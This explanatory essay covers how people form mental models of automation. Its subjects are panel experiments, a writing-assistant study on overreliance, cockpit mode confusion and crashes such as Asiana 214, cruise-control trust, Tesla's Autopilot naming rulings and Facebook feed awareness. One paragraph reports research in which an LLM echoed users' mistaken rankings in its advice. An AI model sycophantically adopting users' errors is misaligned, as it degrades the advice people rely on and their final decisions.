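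They then ran a second experiment with ten students, who were taught no procedures and had to work out how to operate the panel while thinking aloud. Five of them had studied the diagram. These five all started with the main accumulator, which takes at least seven actions, and needed an average of 7.4 to get it working. Four of the five without the diagram happened to find the secondary accumulator first. It takes only five actions, but they needed an average of 26.

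The students thought aloud as they worked, which showed where the difference came from. Those with the diagram explained their actions in terms of power and accumulators. The others worked through the controls from left to right or tried every combination. Half of their button presses in the first two rounds made no sense in terms of the diagram, such as pressing the secondary button with the main accumulator selected. All five of these students said at some point that the device seemed unreliable or arbitrary, three suspected the experimenters of tricking them, and one wanted to throw the machine "out of the window".

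By their last round of malfunctions, though, the students without the diagram needed no more actions than those with it. Trial and error eventually worked because each attempt took almost no effort and the flashing light showed immediately whether it had succeeded.

In a later experiment, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) tested the inference hypothesis more directly by separating the *Star Trek* story from the information about which control affects which path of power. The original lesson had combined them. Thirty students, in four groups, tried to work out the steps in ten situations. Those who learned how the controls related to the power paths needed an average of 6.3 actions, whether or not they also got the story. A third group, who read about the imaginary physics of phasers, including matter-antimatter reactions and "energon rings", but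 learned nothing about the controls, needed 17.7. Those who learned nothing about how the system worked needed 24.3.

The difference between these last two groups was not significant, though with only five people in each, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the physics lesson. But the lesson clearly helped far less than knowing what was connected to what. Kieras also wrote a computer program that worked out the steps from the connections in the diagram and some general rules about the flow of power. It predicted which steps would need the most reasoning, and people's pauses between actions supported its predictions.

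### When the diagram did not help

Staderman (2003), in *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, tried to get the same benefit by showing people the diagram while they worked. He put a version of the panel on a computer screen and compared five displays, with ten students using each. One group saw only the panel, and another saw the panel with the diagram underneath. The students had a printed list of seven procedures, and in each trial they chose from it until they found the one that worked. Those with only the panel averaged 25.6 seconds and 2.55 wrong choices per trial, while those who also had the diagram averaged 34.2 seconds and 3.28 wrong choices.

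Staderman thought that the second display was cluttered and that the students had trouble relating the diagram to the panel because their layouts differed. He also pointed out that Kieras and Bovair had taught their diagram group the model before testing them, whereas his students had it in front of them but had not really learned it. Both explanations are plausible.

The inference hypothesis suggests another reason. Staderman's program chose at random which procedure would work, favouring the two normal ones, so the diagram did little to help students infer which to choose. Many went through the list in order. Two procedures contradicted the diagram, because they involved selecting one accumulator and pressing the firing button of the other. A student who believed the diagram would have had good reason to avoid these two, even though on some trials one of them was the one that worked.

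The size of the disadvantage is uncertain because the statistical analysis treated the 250 trials in each group as independent, although they came from only ten people. This makes the differences look more reliable than they are. The result still shows that an accurate-looking diagram is not always useful, even for almost the same panel.

### Cover letters with planted errors

Rismani and colleagues studied this question with an LLM-based writing assistant, a modified version of CoAuthor. They asked 48 people to use it to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When a participant pressed the Tab key, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text, and the participant could insert one or ignore them all. Participants could also use a separate Instruction Box to ask for particular content or a particular tone.

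Two of every five suggestions contained a planted error. After the LLM produced the suggestions, the program picked two at random and asked the LLM to rewrite each with one mistake in grammar or spelling. The researchers chose this type of error because people mostly agree on what counts as one and can fix it easily. Leaving such errors in the letter would suggest that participants weren't checking the suggestions carefully.

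Everyone watched a video about the assistant before writing. One group's video lasted about four minutes and explained only how to use the assistant, which was meant to give them a functional model. The other group's lasted about nine minutes and added a structural model. It explained that an LLM produced a list of suggestions, which the program then filtered, and gave examples of how the text in the letter and the Instruction Box affected the results. All participants had said beforehand that they knew little about AI writing assistants.

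In a quiz, 79% of the structural group, who saw the longer video, knew that the program filtered the suggestions before showing them, compared with 21% of the functional group. Rismani and colleagues expected the structural group to give the assistant more instructions, accept fewer suggestions with errors and write better letters. They based this partly on safety research and partly on work in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues had taught people how a music recommender worked.

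Instead, the structural group's letters contained more language errors. The researchers measured errors as the number of corrections Grammarly suggested per word. The groups differed by 0.67 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider a medium-sized effect. About 23% of the suggestions that the structural group accepted contained an error, compared with 15% for the functional group. Since 40% of all suggestions contained errors, both groups must have been avoiding the faulty ones to some extent.

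The structural group did not steer the assistant more, either. The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates and gave a similar number of instructions, though the structural group's instructions tended to be slightly more detailed. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant difference between the groups on any of them.

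### How far to trust the result

The evidence for the extra errors is tentative. The study had only 24 people in each group, and the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. The researchers decided on it after seeing the unexpected result and did not correct for running several tests. The difference between 23% and 15% was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.084), although the number of faulty suggestions accepted per word of the letter did differ significantly.

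A pilot study with eight people had found a difference in the opposite direction from the main study's. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions the functional group accepted had errors, compared with 11% for the structural group. Eight people are too few to show much, but the researchers used this difference to decide how many participants the main study needed.

The functional group also had a higher proportion of native English speakers, two thirds compared with 42% of the structural group. When Rismani and colleagues took native language into account, the effect of the video on accepted errors was no longer significant by either measure. They did not report the same check for errors in the finished letters. It may matter more there, because participants wrote around 60% of the text themselves and some of the extra errors may have been their own.

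The study therefore gives fairly weak evidence that learning how the assistant works makes people less careful, and better evidence that it doesn't make them noticeably more careful.

### Why would the lesson help with one system and not the other?

According to the inference hypothesis, the difference is that knowing how the panel's parts were connected let people work out from the lights which button to press, while the video about CoAuthor gave people no comparable way to work out which suggestions were wrong. Someone could understand that the assistant produces likely continuations of a text and still have to read each suggestion to find the mistake. The program had chosen at random which suggestions to spoil, so nothing about the letter or the instructions would have helped either.

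The knowledge in the video was more relevant to steering. A participant who knew how the Instruction Box influenced the LLM could have used that knowledge to write better instructions. But the functional group also knew how to use the box, and everyone could try an instruction and see what happened. In interviews, people in both groups said they chose suggestions that sounded like them or fitted what they had just written, which they could do without knowing how the system worked.

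This explains the lack of improvement but not the extra errors, if those are real. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the structural group trusted the assistant too much. The explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, or made people more confident that they could handle it. Either could have encouraged overreliance, which means accepting wrong output that the user could have rejected. The structural group did rate the assistant as easier to use, with an average of 4.38 against 3.88 on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. One member of the group said they could "either use the suggestions effectively or dismiss them if they are bad".

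Hearing about the filtering could have added to this. The program filtered its suggestions only to remove duplicates and blocked content, but someone who hears that a program filters its suggestions might reasonably assume that it has removed the bad ones. If so, a true statement about the mechanism would have misled people about how much checking they still had to do. The researchers did not test this, and it would be worth asking participants what they thought the filter was for.

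There is also evidence against overtrust. The structural group did not accept significantly more suggestions overall or rate the assistant as significantly more useful. Everyone noticed that some suggestions contained errors, and both groups gave low ratings to the statement that the suggestions were error-free. The survey had no direct question about trust, so the evidence for overtrust comes mostly from the ratings for ease of use.

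Rismani and colleagues also suggest that the structural group paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to their grammar. This would fit with the group's more detailed instructions, since its members had just seen examples of how instructions changed the content. Attention to content should also have made their letters more relevant to the job, but their relevance ratings were only slightly higher, at 3.83 against 3.67. With so few letters, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

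Tiredness is another possibility. The structural group watched an extra five minutes of explanation, and 21% of them then got the easiest quiz question wrong, while everyone in the functional group got it right. The question asked whether it was true that CoAuthor "does not rely on AI", and the researchers think that people missed the word "not", perhaps partly because of the longer video. If the video tired them, they might also have proofread their letters less carefully. Showing the functional group an unrelated five-minute video would have helped to rule this out.

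### What to teach instead

The researchers could have taught participants the pattern in the planted errors. They had asked the LLM for a mistake, such as a wrong word or a verb that did not agree with its subject, within the first eight words of the suggestion. A participant who knew this would have known where to look and what to look for. Under the inference hypothesis, telling participants this in one sentence would probably have helped them more than the additional five minutes of video, even though it would not have explained how an LLM works.

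Errors in ordinary use are less regular, but the same distinction applies. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users how AI systems work, what they can do and what their limits are. The cover letters give little support for teaching how the systems work. They don't count against teaching the limits, because neither video seems to have done much of that. The paper also suggests giving users simple reports on how a system can be expected to behave, which is closer to what the participants lacked.

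Making errors easier to check may matter more than either. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Explaining how an LLM continues a text does not make a spelling mistake easier to check or more worth checking. Underlining the doubtful word would do both, without the user needing to know why the mistake was there.

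Some lessons teach people how to behave towards an AI system rather than how it works. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a short workshop for middle-school students who were using an LLM to solve science problems. Students who had attended were less likely than others to accept a prompt that left out necessary information, and they asked more follow-up questions when the first prompt was too vague. They were not clearly better at telling good prompts from bad ones. The workshop seems to have changed how they responded to a doubtful prompt more than their ability to recognise one.

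Such habits have limits too. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied people ranking items with help from an LLM. When users put their own mistaken rankings into the conversation, the errors spread into the LLM's advice and made both the advice and the users' final answers worse. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the LLM less likely to repeat a wrong ranking directly, but it did not stop the errors from spreading. Users find it hard to spot a mistake in a reply when they made the same mistake themselves, and Koyuturk and colleagues argue that the systems need to change as well.

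## Autopilots in aircraft and cars: losing track of what the automation is doing

An airliner's automation can fly for hours and change what it is doing along the way, whereas the *Star Trek* panel and the writing assistant acted only when someone pressed a button or the Tab key. Pilots therefore need to keep updating their mental model of the automation.

A mode is an operating state that determines how a machine behaves and what its controls do. With caps lock on, for example, a letter key types a capital instead of a small letter. Mode confusion means acting as if a system were in one mode when it is in another, as people do when they type a password without realising caps lock is on. It is a common cause of automation surprises, in which an automated system behaves differently from how its operator expects.

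### How a flight computer changes modes without a command

Modern airliners have a flight management system (FMS) that can fly the plane along a programmed route. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a report for NASA, describes the systems of that time. Pilots could type in a whole route, including altitudes and speeds, for the FMS to follow, or dial a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, and press the button for a mode that would bring the plane to it. They had at least five ways to change altitude. Small labels on the flight displays showed which modes were active.

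Pilots make many mode changes by pressing a button, but the FMS also changes modes on its own. When the plane reaches the altitude the pilot has set, the FMS switches from climbing to holding that altitude. It may also change modes to protect the aircraft. If a pilot selects vertical speed mode, which climbs at a fixed number of feet per minute, and sets too steep a climb, the plane would lose too much speed. The FMS therefore switches to level change mode, which keeps the airspeed safe, and the climb rate the pilot set no longer controls the plane. Similarly, an AI system may behave differently after an update its users did not ask for.

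People usually had to press a key in the wrong mode to cause trouble with a word processor, but a pilot using a flight management system (FMS) can go wrong by doing nothing, because they don't notice a mode change and so don't step in.

Deliberate commands can also have unexpected effects. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. Its pilot selected a lower altitude, and because the plane was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, this also activated open descent mode, in which the engines idle and the automation ignores altitude limits the pilots have programmed. The pilot probably did not expect any mode change, and the crew discovered it only ten seconds before impact.

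Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, liked to say that pilots on highly automated flight decks most often asked three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? A pilot who looks at the mode labels can see what the automation is doing. To work out why and what it will do next, the pilot also needs a mental model of its rules for changing modes.

### Twenty pilots on a simulated flight

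Sarter and Woods tested these mental models with 20 airline pilots, who each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the co-pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer sat behind them and recorded what the pilot did.

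The researchers had collected pilots' reports of automation surprises, and they built the simulated flight around situations that had caused trouble. During quiet periods, they also asked participants what the automation would do in situations there was no time to simulate.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had problems with each of seven less familiar tasks. One of these tasks was to explain, just before departure, how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. During takeoff, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, moves the thrust levers forward to takeoff power and stops controlling them at 64 knots. Below that speed, a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again.

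Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. When the researchers asked directly, three of the 16 realised what they had left out, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. The other four pilots gave the right answer immediately, but one of them thought the step was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

Other situations also revealed gaps:

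- **Takeoff labels.** One mode label shows that the autothrottle is setting takeoff power, and another shows that the pilot can now move the levers by hand. Five pilots expected to see both, 12 expected only one, and three could not predict either.
- **Giving up a landing.** The mode for climbing away from a landing becomes available below 2,000 feet. Five pilots knew this. Eight knew that it depended on altitude but could not remember the figure, four had no idea, and three gave the wrong condition.
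- **Leaving the automatic approach.** The researchers asked how pilots would leave approach mode if a controller told them to turn and change altitude to avoid another plane. Three pilots knew all three ways and three knew two of them. Seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not, and seven knew no method at all.
- **Speed during a descent.** The FMS had two kinds of programmed descent, which controlled speed differently. Nine pilots could explain one kind and eight could explain the other.
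- **Losing the glideslope.** The glideslope is a radio signal that guides the plane down to the runway. When it failed at about 3,000 feet, 54% of pilots knew what would follow, and 15% knew what would happen if it failed below 1,500 feet. Since 54% of 20 is not a whole number, some pilots probably did not answer.

Experience in service made a large difference to performance on only three tasks. It helped pilots remember to activate a mode. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without switching on a mode to pursue it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods compare entering a target to giving instructions to a human crew member, who would know to act on them. However, five experienced pilots and three trainees switched on approach mode without first lowering the altitude setting, and were surprised when the plane did not descend.

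These figures do not measure how often pilots make mistakes on ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods chose situations likely to cause trouble. Some answers also only described what a pilot would do, and a pilot who felt the levers moving forward might well react correctly. But an emergency such as an abandoned takeoff leaves little time to work out what the automation is doing.

### Missing knowledge and weak feedback

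Sarter and Woods blamed both the pilots' incomplete mental models and the displays, which gave weak feedback about the automation. In Norman's terms, the weak feedback was a fault in the system image.

The question about abandoning a takeoff mostly tested knowledge, since the pilots answered it before the plane moved. Thirteen of the 20 did not understand what the autothrottle does during takeoff. Three others could describe its behaviour correctly but had not used this knowledge when explaining how they would stop the plane. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. A written exam would probably have missed the problem in these three pilots.

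The glideslope failure gives clearer evidence of a weak display. Its main sign was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the instrument. Knowing what a lost glideslope means does not help a pilot who hasn't noticed the loss. The layout of the controls may also explain some of the forgotten modes, because pilots typed targets into one unit but had to use a separate panel to switch on the mode that would use them.

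Weak feedback also makes a wrong mental model harder to correct, because a pilot may not notice that the automation did something unexpected, or may notice but not be able to tell why. Pilots also tended to rely on a few familiar methods, and they rarely met situations that would have exposed what they did not know. One told the researchers afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that many pilots were overconfident, since earlier surveys had suggested fewer and milder problems than the simulator revealed.

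They recommended that pilots practise switching between modes in realistic situations, and keep doing so after they qualify. They also wanted designers to make the automation's behaviour easier to follow. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a later summary of this line of research, describes such problems as breakdowns in coordination between people and automation and argues that they are more than isolated glitches.

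### Searching for the point where the models disagree

Testing pilots in a simulator reveals only the surprises that researchers think to test or happen to see. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) proposed finding these surprises by computer before anyone flies the plane. The method describes both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines, which list the states something can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. A program then runs the two machines on every possible sequence of events and looks for a point where they diverge.

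Their example came from a NASA simulator study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions. One crew was climbing from 2,100 feet and had to stop at 5,000. The captain set this as the target altitude, which armed the altitude capture, an instruction to stop climbing at that height. He also selected vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed a button to climb at a constant airspeed instead. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched to a special mode for levelling off smoothly, and the label showing that the capture was armed disappeared. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

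Turning the wheel put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode but did not arm the capture again, so the autopilot was no longer going to stop the climb. At 5,000 feet the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He took over, and the plane levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby and colleagues gave the pilot a simple mental model with three states: holding an altitude, climbing with a limit, and climbing without one. In this model, an armed capture stays active until the plane reaches the target altitude or the pilot cancels it, even if the rate of climb changes. The real autopilot has an additional state, the levelling-off mode, which it enters when the plane nears the target altitude. The table shows how the mental model and the real autopilot each respond to a simplified version of the events.

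| Event | Pilot's mental model | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed mode | Climbing without a limit | Climbing without a limit |
| Pilot arms the capture | Climbing with a limit | Climbing with a limit |
| Plane gets near the target | Climbing with a limit | Levelling off, capture no longer armed |
| Pilot changes the vertical speed | Climbing with a limit | Climbing without a limit |

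The machines already differ in the third row, but this is harmless because the plane will still stop at the right altitude. A mental model should leave out details that make no difference to the pilot, so Rushby and colleagues tell the program to treat "climbing with a limit" and "levelling off" as the same state. The difference in the last row matters because the pilot expects the plane to stop and it won't.

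This example is small enough for people to find the mismatch by hand. Real systems have far too many combinations for that, so Rushby and colleagues use model checkers, programs that can search many millions of states. In a companion study, a model checker found the altitude problem in a fraction of a second. It then found another surprise in a design meant to fix that problem, and another in a further revision. An earlier analysis by hand had identified the automatic change to levelling-off mode as a risk, but had not reported the surprise in the revised design.

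The method depends on having a realistic mental model to compare with the system. In this example the researchers wrote down a model they thought a pilot might have, and they already knew what had gone wrong. They suggest taking models from training manuals, but Sarter and Woods's results show that pilots don't always retain what training covers. Finding a mismatch also doesn't show how often pilots will run into it or how serious it will be.

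The search could still help decide what to teach. A full description of the autopilot would include many details that pilots can safely ignore. Here they need to know only that changing the vertical speed while the plane is levelling off cancels the limit. An instructor can explain that in one sentence, or an engineer can change the design so that pilots don't have to remember it.

### Asiana flight 214

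On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul carrying 291 passengers hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. In its report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident partly to the flying pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation.

Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, reconstructs the flight from the NTSB's findings. The captain at the controls had flown almost 9,700 hours, but only 33.5 on regular flights in a 777. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. The weather was clear and the runway's glideslope signal was out of service, so the crew were landing by sight.

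The plane was too high for most of the approach, by 450 feet at about five nautical miles from the runway. The pilot set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. He then chose a mode called flight level change, expecting it to bring the plane down faster. But the plane was well below 3,000 feet, so the automation began a climb towards that height and the autothrottle moved the thrust levers forward.

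The pilot switched off the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. This stopped the climb, but moving the levers by hand also put the autothrottle into hold mode, in which it no longer controls speed. A label on the flight displays changed to HOLD, but neither the two pilots nor a third observing from the seat behind them noticed.

The pilot believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would hold the 137 knots he had selected. At 500 feet the plane happened to be flying at that speed and was only slightly too high, so the approach looked much better than it was. The engines were still at idle, the plane was descending too fast, and its speed kept falling. When the instructor said "It's low", the pilot raised the nose, which slowed the plane further.

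An alarm sounded at 120 knots. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots, but the engines needed time to build up power. At 103 knots and 39 feet above the ground, the control column began shaking to warn of a stall. The instructor called to abandon the landing, and about three seconds later the plane hit the seawall.

Asiana's training had given the crew some reason to expect help from the autothrottle. If a pilot switches it off and the speed gets too low, it can switch itself back on and add power. An instructor had demonstrated this to the captain in a simulator, and Informa Markets reports that he was "astonished" by it. However, the feature does not work when the autothrottle is connected but in hold mode, as it was on this flight. If the pilot had switched it off completely, it would have protected the plane.

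In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the case, explains how so many pilots missed this exception. He writes that Boeing's operating manual was unclear about it, the airline's training slides left it out, and the simulator demonstration showed only the situation in which the feature worked. An instructor who had come across the exception taught it to his students, including the pilot who was flying that day, but the airline never added it to its manuals. The pilot may have forgotten it, or known it in the inert way that Sarter and Woods describe.

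A US government test pilot who flew the similar Boeing 787 also misunderstood the feature, FlightGlobal reported. AIN quotes NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt as saying the pilot was expecting the aircraft to do something "it was not designed to do".

The faulty mental model was only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed the crew for managing the descent badly, failing to watch the airspeed and waiting too long to abandon the landing, and it thought fatigue had contributed. Cox points out that 28 seconds passed between the speed dropping below 137 knots and the instructor adding power. The crew could have seen from the airspeed that something was wrong, even without understanding hold mode. But because they thought the automation was controlling their speed, they had less reason to check it.

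The NTSB recommended better training on the automation, a simpler design, and more practice in flying by hand. Training alone may not be enough. Dekker (2023) examined the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam, in which the autothrottle had also reduced the engines to idle during the approach. The captain had almost 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737, and the crew's training seemed to meet the industry's standards. Dekker concluded that such training did not give pilots an adequate mental model of how the automation works or how subtle failures affect it.

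Boeing left the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an important function of the 737 MAX, out of the pilots' manuals, so pilots did not even know its name. MCAS automatically pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

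### Cruise control and forgotten limits

Drivers get far less training than pilots. Many learn about a driver-assistance system from a manual, from a salesperson or by using it. Adaptive cruise control, one of the simpler systems, keeps the car at a set speed and slows it to maintain a distance from the car ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over.

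Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how the description drivers are first given of a system affects what they later believe about it. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports this simulator experiment and a second one on real roads. In the simulator, 51 drivers drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks. All used the same cruise control, but one group had read a correct description of it, another had read a description that left out its problems, and a third had read one that included problems the system did not have.

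With experience, the other groups' mental models became more like those of the drivers who had read the correct description. Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though they met the system's limits, because they had expected them. Drivers who had read about nonexistent problems trusted the system less at first, but their trust also grew. Trust fell and did not recover among drivers who had been told nothing about the system's limits.

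The drivers also repeatedly did a visual task while driving, and Beggiato used how often they completed it as a sign of how alert they were to possible trouble. Drivers given the correct description did less of the task when a difficult situation was developing. Those who had not been told about the limits cut back in this way only after the system had failed once. A correct description therefore changed what people did on their first drive, when a surprise could be most dangerous.

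Problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to fade from their mental models, and by the second drive they were already watching less carefully for them. In the simulator this was partly a good thing, since the third group was forgetting problems that did not exist. The road study is more worrying because the limits were real. Fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months, and they too tended to forget limits they had not encountered.

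This result comes from only fifteen people on one route, but it fits what happened in the cockpits. When a system works well, people rarely meet its limits, so they are seldom reminded of them. Drivers may therefore be least prepared for the rarest failures. Beggiato recommends that cars occasionally display reminders of the limits. This seems sensible, although the experiments did not test whether reminders work, and drivers may learn to ignore a message that appears too often.

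### What drivers expect from "Autopilot"

Many people hear a system's name before they read any description of it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research group, published a survey in which about 2,000 drivers answered questions about driver-assistance systems after hearing little more than their names. Of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names. The survey shows that the name alone raises expectations, but not what Tesla owners believe after they have seen the warnings and driven the car.

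An aircraft's autopilot also needs supervision, so "Autopilot" is a defensible name to someone who knows how pilots work. But drivers who have never been in a cockpit may think an autopilot flies the plane while the pilot rests.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla had broken state law by using the misleading terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing. In its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV also objected to Tesla's claim that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla made that claim or when the DMV ruled. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the judge who heard the case found that Tesla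 had intentionally used ambiguity to mislead consumers.

Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and it then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that the company would avoid a 30-day suspension of its licences. Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada.

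Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. In the filing, quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), the company argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear statements that they did not make the car autonomous. It also complained that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor.

Tesla is right that the ruling did not measure what its customers believed. But people may not understand or remember a clear statement they have been shown, as the start pages for private browsing and the cruise-control manual both suggest. A driver might read a warning on the day they buy the car, then drive for months without needing to intervene, while seeing the system's name on the screen and hearing it in conversation.

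In Europe, Tesla has since dropped "Full Self-Driving" as well. Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading in October 2026, because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible for the car. Tesla had offered during talks in September to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). The new name gives drivers a better idea of their role, but not of when they are likely to have to take over. Apart from the name, Tesla's German web page was largely a translation of the American one, and Tesla still promised there that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under the driver's supervision. In the United States, Tesla was still selling the system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*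 (Claims Journal, 2026).

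## The Facebook News Feed: users who did not know an algorithm was there

In 2013, many Facebook users didn't know that an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts appeared in the News Feed, the list of posts on Facebook's home page. They thought it showed everything their friends posted. Pilots and drivers, by contrast, know their automation is there, though they may lose track of what it is doing. Knowing that an algorithm like the News Feed's exists is called algorithm awareness.

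Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. According to Social Science Space, the study took place between April and November 2013. The participants roughly matched the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, although just over half worked or studied at the University of Illinois. All but one used Facebook every day.

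The interviewers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a post with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their News Feed. From the answers to this and other questions, the researchers concluded that 25 of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left any posts out. These 25 knew they missed some posts, but attributed this to scrolling too quickly or not visiting often enough.

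The 15 who knew about the algorithm had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared much more often than others, and seven reasoned that Facebook must leave some posts out because there were so many. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the algorithm. Facebook told managers how many people each post had reached, and they guessed that it filtered personal posts in the same way. Participants who had used Facebook longer or had more friends were no more likely to know.

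Eslami and colleagues concluded that people need to engage actively with a feed to discover the algorithm without outside help. This is plausible, but suspecting an algorithm could also lead people to engage more actively. All 15 participants who knew about the algorithm had adjusted their feed settings, and someone who already suspects that Facebook hides posts has more reason to do that.

### Friends who seemed to have gone quiet

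People whose mental model of the News Feed has no filter need another explanation when a friend's posts don't appear. The researchers learned what explanations participants had been using when they showed them FeedVis, a tool built for the study. It had two columns side by side, one with every post from the participant's friends over the past week or less and the other with only the posts that Facebook had put in the News Feed. Another view sorted friends by how often their posts had appeared there.

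Eleven of the 25 people who hadn't known about the algorithm found they had been wrong about some of their friends. Seven had assumed these friends didn't post. A few thought a friend had left Facebook, and one of them attributed this to the friend's family problems. Others believed a friend had chosen not to share posts with them because they weren't close enough. The participant whose words gave the paper its title said, "I have never seen her post anything!"

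These conclusions followed reasonably from the wrong premise that Facebook shows everything. If it did, a friend who never appeared would have to be either posting nothing or hiding their posts. The mistake also affected how people treated their friends. One participant saw a hidden post from a friend who seemed to need support, and said she would have replied if she had seen it. Another said after the study that she felt "less snubbed" when her posts got little response, because she now knew that many of her friends would not have seen them.

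Eslami and colleagues suggest that when a Facebook developer adjusts a parameter, someone somewhere may start to believe they are unloved. Their study supports a more modest claim, since only a few participants described drawing such conclusions about a friendship. Some may even have been right about the friendship, though for the wrong reason. Facebook chose posts partly based on users' activity, so it may have hidden some friends' posts because the user and the friend rarely interacted.

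Fifteen of the previously unaware participants were very surprised by how much longer the column of all posts was. One compared it to waking up in "the Matrix". Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the algorithm, were dissatisfied or angry when they saw what they had missed, especially posts from close friends and family. When the researchers let participants rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the posts. By the end of the session, 21 participants had come to appreciate the filtering, often because the hidden posts were ones such as birthday messages between other people.

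### What people did in the following months

Two to six months later, the researchers emailed all the participants, and 30 replied. Twenty-one said that they had started trying to influence what they or their friends saw. Thirteen had used feed settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they interacted with friends, for example by "liking" posts more selectively or visiting a friend's page so that the friend would reappear in the feed. Three used Facebook less. One participant stopped using it because she felt that Facebook had lied to her.

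Six people were less satisfied with the News Feed than before, and 24 were as satisfied or more so. Eslami and colleagues write that knowledge of the algorithm increased satisfaction over time, but the 24 include people whose satisfaction had not changed, so the figure doesn't show an increase. The study also had no control group, relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and lost a quarter of its participants before the follow-up.

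The emails did not test whether any of the new tactics worked. Learning that the algorithm existed gave people a better explanation for a friend's silence, and many felt more in control. But people can know that Facebook filters posts without knowing what the filter responds to, and even those who know may have no practical way to change the result.

### Ten theories of one feed

Eslami and colleagues also asked participants how they thought the algorithm worked. Their second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), describes ten folk theories from the interviews, which Quartz lists in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”*. Some people thought that they saw more posts from the friends they interacted with most, or that posts spread when many people liked them. One participant believed that plain text reached more people than photos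 or videos. Others thought that Facebook chose posts at random, or that it was an all-seeing power that nobody could understand.

People formed these theories quickly once they had an interface with "seams", meaning visible hints about what the automation was doing. They could not check whether the theories were right, because Facebook did not publish the details of its algorithm, which reportedly used close to 100,000 factors.

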